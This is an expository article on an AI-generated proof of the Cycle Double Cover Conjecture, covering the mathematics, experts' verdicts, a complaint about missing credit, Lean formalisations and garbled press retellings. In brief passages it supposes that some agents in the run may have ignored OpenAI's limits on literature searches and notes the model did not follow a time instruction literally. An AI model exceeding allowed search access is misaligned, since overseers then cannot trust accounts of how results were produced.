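If λ is 0, all three rules turn both f(a) and f(b) into 0. Only one nonzero three-digit rule does this for a given pair of different nonzero labels, so each of the three rules is either that one or the zero rule. The three rules add up to zero, so the nonzero rule occurs an even number of times, either twice or not at all.

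Adding up the right-hand sides therefore means counting the edges with nonzero rules at each vertex and totaling the counts. Each such edge has two ends, so it is counted twice. The total is even, so it equals 0 in binary arithmetic. This means the equations can never add up to 0 = 1, so the system has a solution, and every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover.

In the two-vertex example, adding the second digit of the equation for *a*, the first digit for *b*, and the first two digits for *c* cancels all the unknowns. On the right, d_a = 010 contributes 1, d_b = 100 contributes 1, and d_c = 000 contributes 0, for a total of 0. If d_b had been 000, the same sum would have given 0 = 1, and no starting labels would have worked. So the proof depends on the particular right-hand sides that the flow produces.

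The proof also depends on labels having exactly three digits, in which case any nowhere-zero flow works. With two digits, a nowhere-zero flow on a cubic graph is just a 3-edge-colouring, so snarks have none. With four digits there are plenty of flows, but more than one nonzero rule can turn both f(a) and f(b) into 0. Three different such rules can add up to zero, which makes λ equal to 0 at a vertex with three nonzero rules, and the parity count fails. Hušek and Šámal prove that every cubic, 3-edge-colourable, non-planar graph, such as the one in the puzzle of connecting three houses to three utilities, has a four-digit flow for which the equations have no solution.

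All the results that the proof relies on were in print by 1985, and the argument that connects them uses only linear algebra and the fact that an edge has two ends. The proof is short partly because it cites the reduction to cubic graphs and the 8-flow theorem instead of proving them, but neither is long or difficult to prove. Oum's exposition, which is meant to be suitable for advanced undergraduates, proves everything except Fleischner's lemma and the theorem on spanning trees.

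### Eight even subgraphs

The proof establishes slightly more than the conjecture. Each of the eight labels determines one even subgraph, so every bridgeless graph has a double cover of at most eight even subgraphs. If the original graph wasn't cubic, shrinking the rings back to vertices turns each even subgraph of the new graph into an even subgraph of the original, so the bound of eight still holds.

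Kintali points out that eight labels may give more than eight cycles, because the edges that share a label may form many separate cycles. In a graph with 100 vertices, where every two are joined by an edge, each vertex has 99 edges. A double cover uses each of these edges twice, for a total of 198 uses at each vertex. A cycle through a vertex accounts for only two of those uses, so any double cover contains at least 99 cycles. Eight even subgraphs are still enough, because an even subgraph may pass through the same vertex many times.

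Hušek and Šámal also show that the method can produce every double cover of a cubic graph by eight even subgraphs, some of them possibly empty. They number the subgraphs with the eight three-bit labels and give each edge the sum of the labels of the two subgraphs that contain it. The two labels differ, so the sum is never 000. At each vertex every label appears an even number of times, so the sums on its three edges add up to 000. The sums therefore form a nowhere-zero flow, and the cover corresponds to exactly one solution of that flow's equations.

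Nobody knows whether eight is the smallest number that always works, but four is not always enough. Suppose that four even subgraphs cover every edge of a cubic graph twice. Combining the first with each of the others, and keeping only the edges that lie in exactly one of the two, gives three even subgraphs that also cover every edge twice. Each of these must contain two of the three edges at every vertex, so colouring each edge by the subgraph that omits it gives a 3-edge-colouring. The Petersen graph has no such colouring, so it needs at least five even subgraphs. According to Zhang, Tutte proved in 1948 that a cubic graph is 3-edge-colourable exactly when it has a cover by four even subgraphs whose cycles can be directed so that each edge is used once each way.

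Graph theorists conjecture that five are always enough. *A tris of perfect matchings in bridgeless claw-free cubic graphs* (Zerafa, 2026) lists this as still open after OpenAI's proof. *Graph Puzzles III.1* (2026) proves it for cubic graphs in which some cycle passes through at least one end of every edge.

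## First verdicts from mathematicians, and the complaint about credit

Thomas Bloom gave the most detailed public assessment of the proof in its first days. He had corrected OpenAI over the Erdős problems and praised its unit distance result, so mathematicians had reason to trust both his praise and his criticism. In a thread on X, which The Decoder quotes at length, he called it "a very nice proof" that was "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s". He also complained that OpenAI's paper did not credit the work he thought the proof was built on.

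Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician and another of the nine who had examined the unit distance result, told Scientific American that the conjecture was well known and had attracted a lot of attention, "and surprisingly, the proof is short". He called it "yet another impressive example" of AI changing mathematical research. Andrew Sutherland expected language models to keep finding easy solutions to "supposedly 'hard' problems".

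All three comments imply that the conjecture was easier than people had thought. Bloom put it in the same category as the unit distance problem. Both were major open problems that needed no big new theory, and he could imagine "many alternate histories" in which somebody solved them decades ago. In May, Gowers had been more worried by the prospect of a proof than of a counterexample. OpenAI now had a proof, but Bloom still attributed the success to the problem being easier than it had looked.

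Some readers on Hacker News took a similar view. ak_111 found this result more impressive than the unit distance one because it was a proof, but thought it relied on a clever trick that the experts had somehow missed. In ak_111's view, AI had still not proved an open conjecture by building a substantial new theory, say of 30 pages or more. Another user, Garlef, added that some mathematicians consider a clever trick a bad explanation of why a theorem is true. That objection doesn't fit this proof very well, because one can see exactly where the proof would fail if the labels had four digits.

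### Why nobody had found it

Sutherland's explanation is that once people regard a problem as hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, so it stays unsolved. In the 2007 entry on the conjecture, DeVos rated its importance as "Outstanding" and answered "no" to whether it was recommended for undergraduates. Oum has since written up the solution for advanced undergraduates. On Hacker News, chaoxu recalled solving a problem about paths as a student with a path version of the conjecture that somebody had proved in the 1990s. Afterward, chaoxu wanted to do the same for cycles, but gave up because that led straight to the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture.

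This explains why outsiders stayed away, but specialists published on the conjecture for decades. François Jaeger proved the 8-flow theorem, helped find the fourfold cover, and wrote the 1985 survey that OpenAI cites for the reduction to cubic graphs. He had every ingredient of the proof available and was plainly not avoiding the problem.

Bloom suggested why people who did try might have missed the proof. He suspected that the key step involved a small, counterintuitive change to an obvious idea. He imagined a mathematician "trying the natural labelling first", finding that the linear algebra failed, and concluding that such an easy approach would never work. An AI, he wrote, "does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations".

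The proof only partly supports this story. The remarks quoted in The Decoder don't specify the natural labelling, but the simplest candidate gives every edge *e* at a vertex the pair *t* and *t* + *f*(*e*), where *f*(*e*) is the edge's flow label and *t* is the vertex's starting label. The linear algebra is then easy, because the two ends of every edge agree if *t* is 000 everywhere. But *t* appears on all three edges at the vertex, and the proof needs each label to appear on two edges or none. *A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* avoids this by choosing one edge, *b*, and adding the flow label of another edge, *a*, to both of its labels, leaving the other two edges unchanged. Nothing distinguishes *b* from the other edges, so this looks like the kind of small variation Bloom had in mind.

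But the choice of a special edge turns out to be unnecessary. Oum picks a label *s* at each vertex and gives each edge the sums of *s* with the flow labels of the *other* two edges:

- for *a*: s + f(b) and s + f(c)
- for *b*: s + f(a) and s + f(c)
- for *c*: s + f(a) and s + f(b)

Each of the three sums appears on two edges, as required, and all three edges follow the same rule. The pairs are the same as OpenAI's, with t = s + f(b).

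These are the only possibilities if the two labels in an edge's pair differ by its flow label. The three pairs at a vertex have six places, and each label that appears must fill two of them, so exactly three labels appear. Because the edges have different flow labels, no two can have the same pair, and each edge has a different two of the three labels. The sum of the three labels is *s*, which determines all the pairs. A mathematician who had tried this approach would therefore have found only eight arrangements at each vertex, one for each value of *s*.

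The linear algebra would not have put that mathematician off either. The obvious first test, the Petersen graph, gives 45 equations in 45 unknown digits, which a computer of the 1980s could have solved easily. These equations have a solution, as do those for every other bridgeless cubic graph. Four-digit labels sometimes fail, so someone who began with them, hoping for more freedom, could have hit a failure and stopped, much as Bloom imagined. Otherwise it seems more likely that hardly anyone wrote down the three-digit equations, since every test would have been encouraging.

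Many people were trying induction instead, removing part of a graph and repairing the cover afterwards. *The Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, an older page on Simon Fraser University's website, describes a "stumbling block to inductive proofs" that researchers had met in many contexts. Suppose every edge has a weight of 1 or 2, and the weights at each vertex add up to an even number. There isn't always a list of cycles that uses each edge as often as its weight requires, which would have helped an inductive proof. The counterexample is the Petersen graph with weight 2 on the five spokes and weight 1 on the two five-edge cycles, the same example on which Souza's attempt failed. OpenAI's proof avoids this obstacle because it deals with all the vertices of a cubic graph at once and removes nothing.

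Bloom also said that an AI doesn't get discouraged. That is true of this run, but language models in general tend to avoid famous open problems. The Hacker News user scarmig thought this was because they have memorised human failures, which makes them abandon promising approaches too early. If scarmig is right, the conjecture's reputation, which Sutherland blamed for keeping people away, keeps models away too, and the persistence in this run came partly from the people who wrote the prompt.

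Measured in hours, the search didn't take much patience. The 64 agents ran for just under an hour, which comes to less than 64 hours of work, or about eight working days for one person, although an agent writes much faster than a person does. Spencer thought that the agents "just worked harder" until they proved the conjecture. OpenAI did not publish the agents' reasoning, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the agents tried many failed labellings or found the right one early.

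Bloom expected AI to settle more conjectures of this kind, which need only existing theory and "a lot of patience and belief". He thought they were "likely only a small proportion of open problems", and that nobody could say in advance which. Sutherland also expected more examples, but didn't guess at a proportion. Outsiders can't estimate the proportion while the companies report only their successes, as Bloom complained they do.

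### The fourfold cover of 1983

Bloom traced the core ideas of the proof back at least to Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger (1983), *Shortest coverings of graphs with cycles*. That paper is about covering every edge of a graph at least once with cycles of the smallest possible total length. It also contains the theorem on fourfold covers.

That theorem begins with the same three-bit flow as OpenAI's proof. Each of its seven even subgraphs comes from selecting one or more of the three digits and taking the edges whose selected digits add up to an odd number. For any label other than 000, exactly four of the seven selections give an odd sum. The label 100, for instance, gives one whenever the selection includes the first digit, as four selections do.

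The graph with two vertices joined by three parallel edges, labelled 100 (*a*), 010 (*b*) and 110 (*c*), gives the following seven subgraphs.

| Digits selected | Edges in the subgraph |
|---|---|
| first | *a*, *c* |
| second | *b*, *c* |
| third | none |
| first and second | *a*, *b* |
| first and third | *a*, *c* |
| second and third | *b*, *c* |
| all three | *a*, *b* |

Each edge appears four times and each of the cycles *ab*, *ac* and *bc* appears twice, so keeping one copy of each cycle leaves a double cover.

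This can't work in a graph where all seven labels are in use. Each of the seven subgraphs contains the edges of exactly four labels, so the total number of label inclusions is always a multiple of four, even if some subgraphs are chosen more than once. A double cover has to include each of the seven labels twice, which makes 14 inclusions, and 14 is not a multiple of four. The same count shows that when all seven labels occur, any exact cover assembled from these subgraphs uses every edge a multiple of four times. A mathematician who tried this obvious idea and saw it fail could reasonably have concluded that three-bit flows were good for fourfold covers and nothing better. That matches Bloom's story more closely than anything in OpenAI's labelling does.

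OpenAI's proof avoids the problem by letting the choice vary across the graph. In the 1983 construction, an edge's flow label alone decides which subgraphs contain it, so two edges with the same label always belong to the same four subgraphs. In the new proof, an edge's pair also depends on the starting labels at its ends, so two edges with the same flow label can belong to different subgraphs. This removes the counting obstacle, but the two ends of an edge may give it different pairs, which could not happen in the 1983 construction. Most of the new proof is about making these pairs match.

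OpenAI's proof also uses the seven selections of digits, but in a different way. Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger applied one selection to the whole graph to produce one subgraph. OpenAI's proof allows each edge to have a different selection, or none, and uses these selections to show that the equations for the starting labels never contradict each other.

So the two arguments have the same starting point, and the step that finishes the new one is missing from the old one. dca2, a Hacker News user who had spent a summer as a research assistant in the field, reached much the same conclusion after a day of checking the proof. dca2 thought one could get part of the way by "duct-taping several papers together", and named four:

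- Tutte (1954)
- Zaslavsky (1982)
- Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger (1983)
- Máčajová and Škoviera (2005)

Even then, it was surprising that anyone would think of combining these four, and the proof would still need "a genuinely novel parity argument at the end". Hušek and Šámal, who have studied the method more closely, place the main novelty a little earlier, in the right-hand sides of the equations, which also go beyond the 1983 paper. Spencer's statement that "There is no new maths here" is therefore wrong. Scientific American was closer when it described the proof as combining methods people had already tried and getting a bit more out of them.

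### The missing citation

The ten references in OpenAI's paper include Jaeger's survey and his article on flows, but not the paper he wrote with Bermond and Jackson. Bloom thought it "a shame" that the earlier work went unmentioned, because someone who read only OpenAI's paper might think the AI had invented the whole strategy. He called this "a frequent issue with AI-generated proofs and papers". Wood had made a similar objection to the unit distance paper in May.

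In OpenAI's defence, the proof doesn't use the fourfold cover, and the paper cites the theorems it relies on. But the introduction also lists partial results the proof doesn't use, such as those for planar graphs and for graphs without a Petersen subdivision. The fourfold cover belongs on that list more than either of these, because it applies to every bridgeless graph and starts from the same flow. Open Problem Garden calls it the "(7,4)-cycle-cover theorem", and a specialist would have noticed that it was missing. The omission also looks worse beside the statement that the proof is "entirely due to" the model.

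Bloom went further and assumed that the earlier papers had been "a big influence" on the proof because, he said, the model's first step with any problem "is generally to search for all related papers" and read them. But OpenAI had limited searches to general background and standard theorems. That would allow the model to look up the fourfold cover, but probably not to search for everything written about the conjecture. Some agents may not have kept to the restriction, since the model didn't follow the eight-hour instruction literally either.

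A model trained on large amounts of web text would very probably have come across the result already, though, without needing to search for it. DeVos's entry has described the theorem since 2007, including its use of the 8-flow theorem, and the 1983 paper is free to read online.

The reference list also suggests that OpenAI's paper draws on at least one source it doesn't name. The last item is Tutte's letter to Fleischner, which OpenAI cites as "personal correspondence". On Hacker News, logicallee asked how a model could have got hold of the letter. The model most likely took the reference from a later book or article, and mahogany found it odd that the paper didn't say which. But Codex wrote the paper after the other agents had found the proof, so the reference may not be evidence of what those agents had read.

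Bloom was probably right that the model knew about the fourfold cover, but it is harder to tell whether that knowledge helped, because anyone who knows the 8-flow theorem can see without reading the 1983 paper that each digit of a three-bit flow defines an even subgraph. The Decoder read Bloom as leaning towards the view that the model had recombined existing knowledge rather than created something new. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had described the unit distance result similarly in May, telling Scientific American that the model had not invented anything "fundamentally new" and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

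The Decoder's article includes no reply from OpenAI to the complaint about credit. The complaint doesn't depend on what the model had read, because mathematicians expect authors to look for closely related work before they publish, even if they found their own proof without it. One more sentence in the introduction would have been enough to acknowledge that work.

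## How the proof was checked

Bloom assumed the proof was right when he complained about credit. Others were more careful at first. The Decoder put "reportedly" in its headline. About ten days after the release, Spencer still called the result "currently a claim", warned that mathematicians had not confirmed it, and expected a verdict "in weeks, not years".

By then graph theorists had mostly finished checking the proof. By 21 July, Carmesin had published a guest post on the Matroid Union, a blog about matroids (structures that generalise both graphs and sets of vectors), in which he wrote "yes, the proof is correct". He pointed to a talk and two written accounts by other experts, and to three computer-checked versions of the proof, one of which he had helped write.

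Eleven days is quick for this conjecture. Clarke withdrew a 2014 attempt after almost three months. But the new part of OpenAI's proof is just over a page long, and dca2, the former research assistant on Hacker News, had spent only a day checking it.

### Geelen's note and Oum's exposition

Within ten days of the release, Jim Geelen, who works in Tutte's old department at the University of Waterloo, had written a short note to clarify the proof "to myself". He was already calling the result a theorem. Geelen warns that the note "offers no new insights", but it's a useful check because a step that doesn't work is hard to restate in one's own words.

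Geelen argues by contradiction. If some cubic graph had no double cover, its equations for the starting labels would have no solution, so some of them would add up to 0 = 1. Selecting those equations gives each edge a rule and each vertex a digit λ, as in OpenAI's proof. But Geelen chooses the offsets so that all three edges at a vertex contribute that vertex's λ, whereas only one does in OpenAI's proof. An edge therefore adds 1 to the right-hand side only if λ is 1 at one end and 0 at the other.

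The number of these mixed edges is even. Every edge at a vertex with λ = 1 has a nonzero rule, so every mixed edge has one. Each vertex with λ = 0 has either two edges with nonzero rules or none, so adding up the number of such edges at each of these vertices gives an even total. That total counts each mixed edge once and each edge with a nonzero rule between two λ = 0 vertices twice, so the number of mixed edges must be even. The right-hand sides therefore add up to 0, and Geelen ends with "Checkmate!"

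Sang-il Oum, who had helped to refute Souza's stronger statement in 2012, gave a talk on the proof and wrote a longer exposition. One of Oum's main changes was to use a rule for the labels that treats all three edges at a vertex alike, so readers needn't wonder whether anything depends on OpenAI's choice of a special edge.

The other change is to the linear algebra. Oum replaces the dual vector spaces in *A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* with an elementary fact about matrices: a vector lies in a matrix's column space exactly when it is orthogonal to the whole left null space. In terms of equations, this means that a system has a solution exactly when every combination that cancels the unknowns on the left also gives 0 on the right. Take three equations between binary digits:

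- x + y = p
- y + z = q
- x + z = r

Each unknown appears twice, so adding all three equations cancels the left-hand sides. A solution can therefore exist only if p + q + r = 0, and in that case x = 0, y = p, z = r is a solution.

Oum also removes the unknown digit ε on each edge. If an edge has the flow label 100, its equation requires the sum of the two starting labels to be either d or d + 100, where d is the right-hand side. So the second and third digits of the sum must match those of d, and the first can be anything. This gives two equations for the edge instead of three, with no extra unknown. The other flow labels work similarly. The Petersen graph then gives 30 equations in 30 unknown digits, instead of 45 equations in 45 unknowns.

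OpenAI's paper cites earlier work for the reduction to cubic graphs and for the existence of the flow, and a mistake in either would invalidate the proof. Oum derives both from two older theorems, Fleischner's lemma and the theorem on spanning trees. To save work, he shows that removing two edges can never disconnect a smallest counterexample. If it could, one could shrink one of the two edges to a point and take a double cover of the smaller graph. Any cycle that crosses between the two halves through the other edge must return through that point, so adding the missing edge back to exactly those cycles would give a double cover of the original graph. Oum therefore needs the flow only for graphs that removing two edges cannot disconnect, which is the easy case.

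He kept revising the exposition into August. He thanks another graph theorist, Vahan Mkrtchyan, for remarks on the presentation, and discloses that GPT-5.6 did parts of the revision under his guidance. In July Hušek and Šámal also rebuilt the argument in terms of faces and used it to count double covers. If the method had been wrong, the mistake would probably have shown up in their counts.

### Four formalisations in Lean

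Careful readers can still miss an error. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check, and a proof written this way is called a formalisation. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the definitions, the axioms, or theorems that Lean has already checked.

An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, but Lean then warns that the result is incomplete. An author can also declare a known theorem as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Anyone who has the code can easily check what a formalisation assumes by having Lean list the axioms behind a theorem.

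Carmesin lists three formalisations and describes them as independent. Krystal Guo formalised the core argument, presumably the step from a flow to a double cover, and told him about it privately. Carmesin wrote the second with Vaibhav Bajpai and Utku Okur. The third is OpenAI's, in a public repository called cdc-lean. Carmesin doesn't say which earlier theorems each one assumes, or how much of the code AI wrote. AI probably wrote much of OpenAI's code, because the discussion he links to took place in a chat channel for AI-authored Lean projects.

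Knight announced the proof with two PDFs and no Lean code. But Hušek and Šámal date the repository to 9 July, the day before the announcement, so OpenAI may already have started the formalisation, or even finished it.

A fourth team, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), gave a much fuller account of its work. *Beyond the Library* describes Theo, a system in which a coordinating AI agent divides the work of formalising a research paper among many others. Theo runs on Claude, a family of models made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Its formalisation of OpenAI's proof is 5,713 lines long and has no gaps. The run used 516 million tokens, nearly all of them text the agents were rereading. It would have cost $438 at Anthropic's list prices, but the team paid less because it had a flat-rate subscription. Theo's formalisation of the unit distance result took 14,831 lines and about $2,480.

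Theo traced the two results that OpenAI's paper cites back to older theorems and declared three of those theorems as axioms: Fleischner's lemma, the theorem on spanning trees, and Oswald Veblen's theorem that every even subgraph splits into cycles. Veblen's theorem is easy to prove by hand. One follows unused edges until a vertex repeats, removes the cycle this closes, and starts again with the remaining edges.

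The team also told its agents to follow the argument in the paper, warning them, "A correct proof that differs from the paper's approach is useless." This was sensible, because agents free to find their own proof might have confirmed the conjecture without checking whether OpenAI's argument was correct.

Theo also formalised a paper from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and found that a lemma in its published proof was false as stated. It produced a counterexample that a computer could check. The theorem may well be true, but the reviewers had accepted a proof that doesn't work. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues report no such problem in OpenAI's proof.

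The people and programs that checked the proof didn't all start from the same earlier results. The following table compares the versions whose assumptions are on record.

| Version | Results used without proof |
|---|---|
| *A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* | Reduction to cubic graphs; existence of a three-bit flow |
| Geelen | The same two results |
| Oum | Fleischner's lemma; the theorem on spanning trees |
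| Kintali | Seymour's 6-flow theorem; Tutte's theorem that turns whole-number flows into flows with labels |
| Soltani Moakhar and colleagues | Fleischner's lemma; the theorem on spanning trees; Veblen's theorem |

These results are decades old, and graph theorists use them constantly. The rest of the proof depends on the flow, which follows from either the spanning trees or Seymour's theorem, so a mistake in one of those two arguments would not invalidate the proof of the conjecture.

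### Checking the statement

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the statement in the code. A person has to read the definitions to confirm that this statement is the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, because the conjecture is written in ordinary language and no program can mechanically compare it with the code.

Some mistakes in a definition would be noticed because they make the statement false, so nobody could complete a proof. For example, if the code required a set of different cycles instead of a list that allows repeats, the statement would fail for the bowtie, whose only double cover uses each triangle twice. Mistakes that make the statement easier to prove are more dangerous, because Lean would still accept a proof. If the code counted any closed walk as a cycle, the theorem would be trivial. If it defined "bridgeless" so strictly that no graph with edges qualified, the theorem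 would be true but would apply only to graphs without edges.

To guard against this, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues first use a tool to strip the comments from the Lean code, so that the author's description of what the code means can't influence the judge. One agent then translates the code back into English and compares the result with the original statement, while another compares the code with the original directly. The team runs both comparisons on two models. For the main theorems, human experts also checked that the formal statement matched the paper.

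As Spencer put it, the Lean code reduces the job from "check every step" to "check the fine print". The fine print is easy to check here because the conjecture needs only a few definitions: graph, bridge, cycle and double cover. A graph theorist who knows some Lean could read it in one sitting. OpenAI had already given all of these definitions in the first lines of the prompt, even specifying that two parallel edges form a cycle of length two. The prompt excludes edges from a vertex to itself, which the published theorem allows, but such edges are trivial to cover.

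### Rerunning the prompt

This checking doesn't test OpenAI's account of how it got the proof. Lean verifies that a proof is valid, regardless of who or what wrote it or how long it took to find. The obvious way to test the account is to give the published prompt to the same public model. Nobody is known to have published the result of such a rerun.

Kintali wrote a paper with Codex and submitted it on 13 July. He presents it as a proof of the conjecture in its own right, while acknowledging that OpenAI had announced its proof the same week. His paper is useful for checking OpenAI's proof because he spells out many details that OpenAI leaves to the reader, such as what happens to a vertex with only two edges. However, it is poor evidence that a model can find the proof a second time, because OpenAI's version had been online for three days when he submitted his, and the central equation is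 the same in both, including the letters *t*, ε, *f* and *d*.

If the estimate on Hacker News was about right, rerunning the model would cost a few hundred dollars per attempt. The model's output varies between runs, so a single failure would be compatible with OpenAI's account, and a single success wouldn't show how often the model fails. It would take perhaps ten or twenty runs to estimate the success rate, which is what outsiders most want to know.

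The test was also hard to run fairly after 10 July, because a permitted search for background on cycle double covers could turn up the proof itself. The model might not obey the ban on looking for a solution, so a fair test would require cutting off its web access. That would change the conditions of the original run. Newer models can't be used instead, because they may have seen the proof in training.

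Outsiders therefore have to take OpenAI's word for the hour, the 64 subagents and the claim that the mathematics was "entirely due to" the model. They can't confirm that nobody at the company steered the run, or that the agents kept to the limits on searching. OpenAI's account is still believable, because other researchers got new results from the same public model within weeks. Ragavan, for one, checked on it every two hours and redirected it, however. A rerun would test the claim that OpenAI's model needed no such help.

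### Journal review

As of December 2026, no journal is known to have published the proof. Hušek and Šámal noted in July that it had not yet appeared in a refereed publication and pointed to the Lean formalisation instead. In September Zhang, who has written two books on the subject, still cited only OpenAI's document.

Zhang also wrote that OpenAI had "announced a proof", probably without meaning to express doubt. Hušek and Šámal use similar wording in their abstract, and a page later they write that OpenAI has proved the conjecture. Graph theorists relied on the result without waiting for a journal to publish it.

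Referees would probably add little to what is known about the proof's correctness. They normally read a paper as Geelen and Oum did, and seldom check it in as much detail as Lean does. But they also look at how a paper treats earlier work, and a referee who knew the field would very likely have asked OpenAI to cite Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, the one correction Bloom wanted.

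## How the press reported it

Journalists wrote about the proof before graph theorists had finished checking it. Most reports came out within ten days of OpenAI's announcement, on technology sites and in smaller news outlets. Scientific American appears to have been the only large publication to devote an article to the proof, and at least one newspaper translated part of that article. Outlets changed details as they repeated the story, and several of the changes made the model look more independent than it was.

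### The first reports

The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, based its report on Bloom's thread and gave a section to his complaint about credit, a complaint that Scientific American left out. It also examined the prompt closely.

The Decoder stated the conjecture less carefully, leaving out the condition that the graph has no bridge. It described the question as whether cycles can cover every edge twice in "any network of vertices and edges". The answer to that question is no, because two points joined by a single edge contain no cycle. The article later mentions agents looking for reductions that "accidentally create new bridges", which a newcomer could not have understood.

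On the morning of 12 July, the Chinese technology site DoNews published a one-paragraph news flash, *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 小时内证明循环双覆盖猜想* (2026), whose title means that the model proved the conjecture within an hour. According to a disclaimer underneath, an AI model generated the text automatically, and it is for reference only. The flash gives more of the mathematics than Scientific American did. It correctly lists the reduction to cubic graphs and the 8-flow theorem, but wrongly attributes the rest of the proof to linear algebra over GF(3).

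GF(3) is the number system with elements 0, 1 and 2, in which 1 + 1 = 2. The proof uses binary digits and wouldn't work in GF(3), because its last step needs the two counts of each edge to cancel. The mistake probably came from F_2^3, the paper's notation for the set of three-bit labels. When a program extracts the text of OpenAI's PDF, the 3 ends up beside the F and the 2 drops to the next line.

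DoNews also reported that the model had worked offline throughout and that no literature was cited. But OpenAI had allowed some searches, and *A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* has ten references. The claim that no literature was cited may be a garbled version of Bloom's complaint about credit. The report implied that the model had solved the problem without consulting anything, whereas Bloom suspected that it had read everything it could find.

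### Scientific American's explanation

In May, Scientific American called the unit distance result "AI's biggest math breakthrough yet". Less than eight weeks later, on 14 July, it ran an article about the new proof under the headline "ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture".

In his July article, Joseph Howlett attributed the success mainly to encouragement. The line under the headline gives the secret as "Tell it to believe in itself", and Howlett wrote in his opening paragraph that "all it took" was telling the AI not to give up. His interview with Sutherland gave this some support, since Sutherland thought that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the effort.

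In Scientific American, Howlett described the instruction to spend at least eight hours as perhaps the most important one, but didn't mention that the run took less than an hour. Someone who read only that article would naturally have assumed that the model worked for eight hours and succeeded through persistence. The Decoder had reported both figures.

OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof existed. That is a belief about the problem, so "believe in itself" doesn't quite describe the instruction. Howlett compared the right way to handle these models to a schoolteacher's "mix of affirming praise and stern directions". OpenAI's prompt has plenty of stern directions but no praise.

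Howlett did report that OpenAI had the model delegate to as many as 64 agents, and explained that combining AIs "in communication with one another" helps prevent false proofs. The report left out the more unusual part of the design, which was to limit communication in the early rounds. A pep talk is easier to describe to the public, and to put in a headline, than a register of approaches.

Howlett also attributed the result to the choice of problem, writing that AI companies "scour the mathematical literature" for problems their models can solve, and keep finding "easy" ones that look hard but could have been proved all along. This agrees with what Sutherland and Bloom had said. But Jaeger's long work on the problem suggests that a proof that is easy to read may still be hard to find.

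The label "easy" also came only after the model had succeeded. If a conjecture counts as easy because an AI proved it, then no proof can be evidence that the AI is good at mathematics. A fairer test would be to ask graph theorists beforehand which open problems they expect to have short proofs. Howlett, who put the word in quotation marks, may have had the same doubt.

The article presents the proof as part of a larger effort, in which OpenAI and its competitors invest in pure mathematics "as a way to benchmark the technology's ascent towards reasoning". This fairly describes the companies' interest, but the July release was a poor benchmark because OpenAI did not report the number of failures, which is necessary to calculate a score. The release worked better as a product demonstration. Howlett dated the model's full public release to Friday 10 July, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026),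 the safety report for the launch, is dated Thursday 9 July.

### Eight loops or eight colours

Howlett made one significant mathematical error, writing that the proof shows "no more than eight well-chosen loops" are enough for any graph without a bridge. In fact, eight even subgraphs are enough, each of which may consist of many separate loops.

Howlett's version is much stronger than the actual theorem, and it is false. If ten points are all joined to one another, at least nine loops are needed, because each point has nine edges, each edge must be used twice, and a loop passing through a point uses two edges there. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI's proof does produce eight sets of edges. But the paper describes each set as "a disjoint union of cycles", so a single set can contain several loops. Howlett's description of the excluded graphs is also slightly too narrow. It mentions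 "big sections" joined by a single edge, like twin cities with one road between them, but an edge that connects just one point to the rest of the graph is also a bridge.

The Australian broadcaster Adam Spencer, writing around 20 July, found a better way to explain the proof to people without any mathematics. He imagines a council planning bus routes. Every route has to be a loop, so that the buses get back to the depot, and every street has to be on exactly two routes. The planners paint each street with two of eight colours, so that any colour that reaches an intersection is on exactly two of the streets there. A bus that follows one colour then has exactly one way to leave each intersection it reaches, and eventually returns to where it started.

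This is very close to how the proof works, and unlike Howlett, Spencer doesn't limit the number of loops, since one colour can mark several loops in different parts of town. But Spencer claims that the painting is possible on every map without a bridge, and the ten points are a counterexample to that too. Where nine streets meet, two colours per street make 18 places to fill, but eight colours arriving on two streets each fill only 16. The rule is right when exactly three streets meet at every intersection, the case OpenAI's proof treats directly. At a larger intersection, a colour may have to arrive on four or more streets.

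Spencer's article also highlighted a local mathematician, George Szekeres, who was born in Hungary and spent decades at the University of New South Wales. Like the DoNews text, it doesn't mention Tutte.

Spencer's list of further reading is unusually good for a popular article. It includes both of OpenAI's documents, Bloom's thread and the 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI left out of its own references. Spencer doesn't discuss the complaint about credit.

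### Retellings in Russian and Arabic

On 17 July BFM.ru, the website of the Russian radio station Business FM, published *ChatGPT за час доказал математическую гипотезу 50-летней давности* (2026), or "ChatGPT proves 50-year-old mathematical conjecture in an hour". According to the summary under the headline, the neural network "itself explained" that it had delegated the work to 64 virtual assistants and asked them to spend as much time as possible before answering or refusing.

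The model gave no such explanation. The coordinating agent did hand out the work, so "delegated" is accurate, but people at OpenAI had written the prompt that told it to do so and to take its time. BFM.ru presented the most important human contribution to the result as the model's own idea.

Three days later the regional news site Yuzhny Federalny published a short article by Elena Bystrova, *ChatGPT за час нашла доказательства 50-летней математической гипотезы* (2026). Bystrova's wording is close to BFM.ru's, including the 64 virtual assistants and the choice between an answer and a refusal, so one probably drew on the other or both used the same source. That source can't have been Scientific American alone, since Howlett never mentioned the hour that appears in both headlines. Bystrova corrected the worst error by writing that OpenAI had published the instructions.

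Other details differed more from the original. Howlett had quoted one Princeton mathematician, Noga Alon, who said that AI tools were already changing mathematical research. Yuzhny Federalny attributed this opinion to "mathematicians from Princeton University". It also attributed Howlett's own comparison with a schoolteacher to "scientists". Both changes gave the story more authority than it had, because a Russian reader would have thought that a group of Princeton mathematicians had assessed the proof and that researchers had studied how to prompt the model.

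The headline uses the plural of the Russian word for "proof", which normally means "evidence", and evidence is much weaker than a proof. The article describes the assistants as "processing various algorithms", although their job was to look for a mathematical argument. It ends with an unrelated paragraph about AI models doing worse than physics-based ones at forecasting extreme weather, which Bystrova introduces as a weakness that came to light "at the same time".

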